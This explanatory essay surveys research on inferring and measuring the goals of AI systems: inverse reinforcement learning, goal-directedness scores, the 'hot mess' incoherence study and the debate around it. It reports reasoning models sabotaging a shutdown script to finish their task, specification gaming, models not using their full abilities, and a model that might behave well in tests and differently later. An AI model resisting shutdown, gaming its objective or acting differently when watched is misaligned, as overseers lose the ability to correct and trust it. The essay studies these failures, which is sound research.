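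Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 such drivers in a simple grid world and tried to recover their biases from 125 journeys each. They estimated biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias rarely affects how they drive. The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, from about 12 minutes of driving each. The researchers have not yet tested it on human drivers.

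They also tried to use ordinary IRL to explain a driver who ignored ice, which meant assuming that the driver saw everything and liked ice. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach its destination. It also drove over only one of two ice patches that the original had crossed about equally often. This is good evidence that misattributing an error to a goal can lead to bad predictions. But the fitted reward function could only add a bonus for driving over certain patches, so the failure doesn't show that a more elaborate one would also have failed.

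**Agents that are still learning.** A person who has just joined a film service may watch several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from choices made during such a period. They compare a no-regret learner, whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, with a Boltzmann learner. The Boltzmann learner's estimates of the rewards become accurate, but it continues to choose by the logit formula, so it will always pick worse options occasionally.

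A no-regret learner's choices reveal which option it prefers but not by how much. If a program has always bought from the same supplier, that supplier might be cheaper by 50, cheaper by 1 or no cheaper at all, since the program would have no regret in any of these cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method of inference can determine the size of the difference from such behaviour. A Boltzmann learner reveals more, because how often it chooses each worse option indicates how much worse that option is. If the learner's estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

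So an agent that makes the right kind of errors can reveal more about its goal than one that makes none. But the observer must know the agent's precision and have reason to think that its errors follow the formula, because errors that don't, such as Version B's on toner, would only mislead.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer possible reward functions from several imperfect demonstrators. They assume that someone can state a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible, but they assume nothing about how the errors arise. They keep every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

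Suppose the company's products fall into ten kinds, each making up a tenth of the orders. Version B buys expensive toner, version C expensive envelopes and version D expensive staples, but all three buy cheap products of every other kind. The company doesn't know whether it should want low or high prices for each kind of product, but it knows that no program loses more than 1 per order on average. Each wrong choice loses 10.

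| Possible goal | Version B's loss per order | Version C's | Version D's | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low prices on everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Low prices except on toner | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Low prices except on toner and envelopes | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Low prices except on toner, envelopes and staples | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| High prices on everything | 9 | 9 | 9 | No |

Low prices on everything is the only substantive goal that fits the limits, although every program makes mistakes by that standard. A reward function under which nothing matters would also fit, because no behaviour can fall short of it. To avoid selecting that function, Kim and colleagues choose, among the functions that fit, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor policy.

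Kim and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the best behaviour under the true reward function fell short of the optimum under the inferred one, so a perfect inference would score zero. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The score of a standard method that assumes noisy optimality barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often. Kim and colleagues also prove that, on some data, their method can get arbitrarily close to the truth while the standard method, and another that relies on rankings of the demonstrators, stay wrong by a fixed amount.

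Their method works best if the demonstrators fail in different ways. Three copies of version B would leave "low prices except on toner" as a possible goal, since none of them falls short of it. The method also needs limits on how far the demonstrators fall short of the goal, which are hard to know before the goal has been identified. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the results.

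### Predicting what an agent will do next

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows everything the agent would ever do, but a real observer has only a record of past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well such a record predicts behaviour in new situations. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see that utility, and that the agent has correct beliefs about what its actions do in the environment where it learned. They prove that even under these favourable assumptions, the agent's choice in a new situation may be unpredictable.

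Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients had blood pressure at a certain level. For these patients, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will it choose?

For the other 60% of patients in training, nobody saw what would have happened at the new level. Treatment 1 might have helped none of them and treatment 0 all of them. The system could therefore believe that treatment 1 will work for as few as 40% of the new patients, and treatment 0 for as many as 80% (the 20% it was known to help, plus the 60%). It could also believe that treatment 1 is better. Both beliefs are consistent with the training data, so an observer can't rule out either choice.

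Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out an action exactly when another action's lowest possible value, in the agent's view, is higher than this action's highest possible value. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the patients in training had had blood pressure at the new level. In general, an agent is easier to predict in conditions that were common in training, and data from several environments can narrow the range further. If the agent knows that its environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

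The observer can rule out fewer choices if the agent makes mistakes. If the agent reliably rejects an option only when another seems better by more than some margin, the observer can rule out an option only when the difference in value exceeds that margin. And if the agent has learned to pursue something other than the utility the observer sees, the observer can't use past behaviour to rule out any choice without knowing how closely the two are related.

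These results concern beliefs, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's concern goals. Even if we knew that a purchasing program's goal was to keep costs low, we could not predict its orders from a supplier with an unfamiliar delivery charge without also knowing its estimate of that charge.

### Which assumptions are factual?

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption normative if observations can't establish it. Some of these assumptions are claims about how an agent works, which inspecting the agent might establish even though its outward behaviour doesn't. Others are judgements about which outcomes should count as success, and no inspection of the agent can establish those.

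Their own example shows what inspection can do. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and both show their cards. She may want to win money and think her cards are good enough. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites, but either one explains the call when paired with the matching belief about Bob's cards.

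If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. We could tell from the code which goal she had, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really was an estimate of that chance.

Most of the methods for inferring goals combine a factual claim with a judgement.

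| Assumption | Evidence that could count against it | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Errors follow the logit formula | Error rates that stay the same as the stakes rise | Whether the more frequent choice is the right one |
| A driver overlooks some objects | Eye movements that show the driver looking at them | Whether the assumed goals are the right ones |
| A losing bet reveals a false belief | The same person makes the bet after being told, and accepting, the true odds | Whether an unusual taste for the bet should count as a mistake |
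| Only choices that hold across frames count | None, because this is a rule and not a prediction | Which features are frames |
| A demonstrator falls short by at most a stated amount | Its results on tasks with an agreed standard | Whether that standard applies to the new task |

The judgements are easy for the purchasing program because the company can say that it wants low costs. The remaining question, why the program overpays for toner, is factual. If a shopper buys expensive toner for her own printer, we might not be able to tell whether the purchase was a mistake even if we knew everything about her brain. We could ask her, but her answer might depend on how we phrased the question.

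These judgements matter more when the observer can also act. An advertising system might manipulate people into buying a product and then conclude from their purchases that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system that instead concludes that people have stable goals but pursue them poorly could serve those goals better by taking decisions out of their hands.

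## When an AI system fails, is it pursuing another goal or failing at the given one?

Anyone who studies people's goals usually sees each choice only once. The developers of an AI system can give it the same task a hundred times from the same starting point, test its abilities one at a time and record what happens inside it. They still need assumptions about its goal, because any behaviour is compatible with any reward function given a suitable planner, but they can learn much more about how it fails.

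### Three kinds of failure

An AI system may fail because it lacks the ability to do the task, because it competently pursues a different goal, or because its behaviour is too erratic to serve any goal consistently.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues gave AI models up to five virtual blocks of known height and asked them to build two towers as equal in height as possible. The test environment replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted distracting text from Wikipedia. No model did the task perfectly, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, did nearly as well as their scores on the separate steps predicted. These two seem to have used almost all the ability they had and fallen short because it was limited.

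Jeremy Schlatter and co-authors asked reasoning models to work through a series of problems, and also told them to allow a shutdown. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on, which takes skill, so inability doesn't explain it. They were probably still pursuing the assigned task, under a reading of the instructions that the experimenters hadn't intended, rather than trying to preserve themselves, as it first appeared. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two other researchers found the resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems.

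A system that games the score used in its training, like the boat-racing program that circled in a harbour, also competently pursues the wrong thing.

Graham and colleagues report a recent case of erratic behaviour. They took a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with extra training on insecure computer code and asked it 20 times who it was. Its answers described five incompatible identities, whereas ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. The extra training had also cut the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 94% to 78%, so reduced ability may explain some of the contradictions.

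### Measuring goal-directedness against random choice

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we can attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, puts a number on how much it helps. For a known goal, the calculation works as follows:

1. Write the goal as a utility function.
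2. For each average level of utility that the agent could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this policy is logit choice, and a higher precision β means a more successful agent.
3. Find the β that best predicts the agent's choices. The score for a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the agent did.
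4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

For a decision between n options, this gives

MEG = max over β of E[ln P_β(choice)] − ln(1/n).

MEG is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information. In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Its MEG for getting cheese is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum with two options.

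Version A of the purchasing program picks the cheaper quote 90% of the time, so the best prediction gives the cheaper quote a 90% chance. Its MEG for minimising cost is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats per order.

Over 100 orders, this adds up to about 37 nats, which makes the program's record about 10^16 times as probable under the logit policy as under coin tossing. We can therefore be sure that its low costs are not due to chance.

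Version B also scores 0.37, because a logit policy for low cost treats paper and toner alike. The measure therefore does not depend on where the errors occur.

MEG also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from pursuing its opposite. The precision β can be negative, which makes the policy favour worse options. A buyer that always takes the more expensive quote is therefore perfectly predictable from the utility function for low cost, and scores 0.69, the same as a perfect cost minimiser. MacDermott and colleagues point this out. They see MEG as measuring how unlikely an agent's results are to be an accident, and very bad results can be as unlikely as very good ones. Making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random choice would distinguish the two cases.

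If we don't know the agent's goal, we can calculate MEG for every utility function in some set and take the highest score. The last column of the table shows this score for functions that depend on price and product.

| Policy | MEG for low cost | With the sign added | MEG for the best function of price and product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cheaper quote | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Version A | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
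| Version B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the dearer quote | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

With the wider set, version B gets the highest possible score because "low prices, except on toner" predicts every order. This is true whether the orders result from a goal or a reversed sign.

The set of utility functions also has to be limited. If utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

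An agent's score depends on how hard its goal is to achieve. In one experiment, agents had to reach the corner of a grid without falling off a cliff. As the target grew from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it dropped, because many policies could reach a large target and success was weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. Similarly, a buyer that always picks the cheapest quote would score 2.3 when choosing from ten quotes and 0.69 when choosing from two.

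MEG is also limited to situations in which someone has observed the agent. Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" would have predicted its behaviour in training equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation may distinguish a system's real goal from one that merely coincided with it.

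### Ability and effort

A low MEG score may mean that an agent isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't good enough to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two by comparing an agent's results with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (agent's average result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did only as well as chance. An agent that does worse than chance gets a negative score, so this measure does distinguish a goal from its opposite.

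Compared with always paying the higher quote, version A saves an average of 9 per order, and a coin toss would save 5. Suppose the company gives version A a separate test that only requires identifying the lower of two quotes. If it answers perfectly, it is able to save 10 per order, so its score is (9 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.8. If it also gets one answer in ten wrong in the test, it is able to save only 9, so its score is 1 and its errors on real orders are due to inability.

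Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks without knowing their heights. It could measure each block any number of times, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. Every model took fewer measurements per block than when it only had to estimate a height, and most built shorter towers than their measuring skill allowed. In a similar task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

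The models ranked in a similar order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. The score also differs from task success. OpenAI's GPT-4o was excellent at building a specified tower when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when building was one step among several. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

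This method assumes that a model understands how the steps fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always did, although on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The method also assumes that a short task demands less commitment than a long one, and that the separate tests therefore bring out a model's full ability.

The more serious limitation is that the score concerns only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that took one measurement per block would then be failing at the given task but doing well at finishing quickly, and it would get the same score as a model that pursued no goal very hard.

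### How much depends on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such score measures an objective property. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can always describe a goal more finely, and each description gives a different utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, and does not reveal a goal inside the system.

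They also object that MEG treats the agent's surroundings as passive. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to anticipate the other, which may be bluffing, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. AI agents are increasingly in this position, as they deal with people and each other.

The purchasing program supports their first point, since version B's score rises from 0.37 to 0.69 when we allow utility to depend on the product. But anyone who uses the same variables and set of functions will calculate the same score, so it is relative to the chosen description without being a matter of taste. Cost efficiency also depends on which prices we choose, and an accountant can still get it wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. They would rather observe agents in realistic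 simulations, which may be a better way to predict harm, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as failures.

### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Hägele and colleagues set the choice of goal aside and ask whether an AI system fails in the same way each time. The title of their study comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. They divide a system's error into two parts:

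error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average.

To apply this to the purchasing program, we score a correct choice as 0 and a wrong one as 1, and imagine running each order many times. Version A averages 0.1 on every order, so its squared bias is 0.01. Its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or nine tenths of its error. Version B always scores 1 on toner and 0 on everything else, so its variance and error incoherence are both 0.

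| Program | Error per order | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Version B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Version A with only 1% errors | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always the dearer quote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike MEG for low cost, this measure separates version A from version B, because it uses repeated attempts at the same order and not just the overall error rate.

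In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic version of the formula, but squared error gave similar results.

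Their firmest finding is that, on every task, a model's errors were most incoherent on the questions where it reasoned longest or took the most actions. When they split repeated attempts at a single question at the median length, the longer half also showed more error incoherence, although it was about as accurate as the shorter half. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer to one question about disconnection in nearly every sample.

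The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

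A larger reasoning budget made errors slightly less incoherent for most of the models. Averaging several attempts helped more, because it divided the variance by the number of attempts without changing the bias. But the effect depends on how the attempts are combined. Averaging three runs of version A would lower its error incoherence from 0.9 to 0.75, but a company choosing between two suppliers can't average the answers. If it takes the majority answer instead, the error rate falls but error incoherence rises to 0.97.

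Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes research on badly specified training objectives relatively more important. They expect both variance and departures from the training objective to shrink as models improve, which would leave any gap between that objective and what people wanted. But they believe none of their own tasks had a meaningful gap of this kind, so the study can't show how often models game their training scores.

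### Critics and a change of wording

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error incoherence doesn't account for the size of the error. Its example is a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of this model's error is incoherent, but it would still pursue its goals very reliably. The table shows the same problem. Cutting version A's errors from 10% to 1% makes it a much better cost minimiser but raises its error incoherence to 0.99. A reply under the post, from the study's side, argues that such a model would still be safer than one with consistent errors, because its lapses would differ between copies and over time. That is a fair point about the lapses, but we also need the error rate to know how often they will happen.

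The critic also points out that a consistent lack of ability counts as bias. In the optimiser experiment, the smallest networks stalled because they couldn't follow the path, and nobody would say they had a wrong goal. Version B has an error incoherence of 0 whether it prefers expensive toner or can't convert boxes to cartridges. The reply includes a question about what the critic means by propensity as opposed to ability, but no way to separate them. One way would be to test ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues did.

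Task difficulty may explain part of the trend with length, because models reason longer on harder questions, and those questions may also produce more varied mistakes. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, so they compared long and short attempts at the same question. The comparison helps, but the questions themselves could still contribute to the trend. On many questions, a short argument may lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more whichever model wrote them. The link between length and error incoherence would still be real, but it would reflect the questions more than the models.

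A commenter on the post notes that the best strategy is sometimes random. An auditor who always checked the toner invoice would be easy to cheat, but one who varied the checks would look incoherent to anyone scoring each check against a fixed answer. Another worry is that a model might behave well during tests and pursue its own goal later. Defenders of the study answer that this would show up as bias, since the model would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. But researchers could measure that bias only if their tests included the situations where the model behaved differently.

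The replies also include concessions. One offers "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the study measured, and contains an admission that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The other includes an apology for a hastily written blog post. The revisions are small but important. The earlier abstract says that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become", while the revised one says that their failures become more incoherent. The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent. The revised abstract keeps the prediction about industrial accidents.

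The narrower claim is not enough to support that prediction. Hägele and colleagues reply that measured trends have often extended from small models to large ones, and that they trust such trends more than thought experiments. The trend with length may well continue, but it was measured on tasks with a known right answer. A model that chose its own way of running a company for a year would be in a very different situation.

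### Later results from newer models

Graham and colleagues argue that a coherent agent may also vary its answers because the question is ambiguous, as with the shutdown instructions, or because the agent is indifferent. For example, a program that switched between two suppliers quoting the same price would not be making an error. In one study, a model had to choose which country's citizens to save and picked each country with some probability. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

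To rule out these explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obvious answer, for example whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers by position, so that no single agent could sincerely hold the positions of two different groups at once. The score for a question is the entropy of the shares of answers in each group, the same measure of uncertainty as in rational inattention. If version A made two mistakes in 20 attempts at the same order, it would score 0.33, equivalent to about 1.4 equally common positions. Version B would score 0, equivalent to one position.

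The 16 standard chat models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged 0.06, or 1.06 positions. The version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. Researchers use models like this as stand-ins for AI systems with bad goals. Graham and colleagues doubt that a model which contradicts itself so often is a good substitute for one that pursues a bad goal consistently. Another version, trained on data matching Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was, so it seems to have learned to mention Hitler rather than to play him.

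Lost ability can't explain all of this, because several of the erratic versions did as well as ordinary GPT-4.1 on the maths problems. When the researchers mixed ordinary data into the narrow training of two politically slanted versions, those versions' answers became about as consistent as the original model's.

These results make it less likely that the standard models are incoherent on simple questions. They provide little evidence about long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence, because the models worked without tools and most had their separate reasoning mode switched off. Twenty samples can also miss a rare contradiction, and the answers to these questions tend to be ones that developers train chat models to give. Graham and colleagues take Hägele and colleagues to claim that coherence declines with model size, which is stronger than the revised wording of that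 study. They add that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same study's data.

### Reading the reasoning and looking inside

We can learn more about why an agent fails by changing its situation and seeing whether it still fails. A LessWrong post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests that an agent may fail on a long task because it has lost track of early information, never looked for information it needed, or weighs its values badly. The post proposes repeating the information just before the decision, then giving the agent a way to ask for more. If the agent still failed after both changes, that would suggest the problem lies in its values, though a missing skill could have the same effect. Nobody has yet run this test on the study's data, but it would be easy to try on version B by adding a reminder, just before each toner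 order, that boxes hold several cartridges.

Written reasoning can rule out some explanations. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure the blocks again, so a failure to think of that step doesn't explain why it stopped. A model's statements about its own goals are much less reliable. Graham and colleagues asked the version trained on insecure code whether it had any goals that its developers hadn't intended. One sampled answer described a goal of gaining as much power as possible, and another described breaking rules to make the world a better place. A reader who saw only one of these answers would get a clear and possibly false idea of the model's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard add that people who interpret reasoning logs by hand bring in their own judgement.

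The company can therefore treat its program's reasoning as a source of hypotheses. If the log includes the claim that the more expensive cartridges hold more ink, the company can add the ink volume to both quotes. A program that was acting on this belief should switch to the cheaper cartridges when the volumes are equal. If it keeps overpaying and a new reason appears in the log each time, these reasons probably don't drive its choices.

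Researchers can also study a model's internal activity by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some fact from the numbers inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes with tests of behaviour, because an agent may fail consistently from limited ability rather than from lack of a goal. Researchers use the probes to look for the agent's picture of its surroundings and its plans for the next few steps, so that they can check whether its actions make sense given what it represents.

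If version B were a neural network, a probe could show which toner supplier it represented as cheaper, so the company could look for a false belief without asking the program. But a probe can also find information that the network never uses. To check whether this representation affects the choice, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the network chose a different supplier.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many ways a network can implement the same goal. This is weak evidence against probes of internal activity, because the experiment used the fixed weights of very simple networks, not the activity of a large model as it runs. Rajcic and Søgaard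 also accept that their classifiers may have been at fault.

Their other argument applies even to a perfect probe. A mouse may learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without needing an internal representation of cheese. A probe might establish beyond doubt that a purchasing program looks for the smallest number in the price column. But whether this minimises cost depends on whether the suppliers include delivery in the price, and that information is in the quotes, not in the program.
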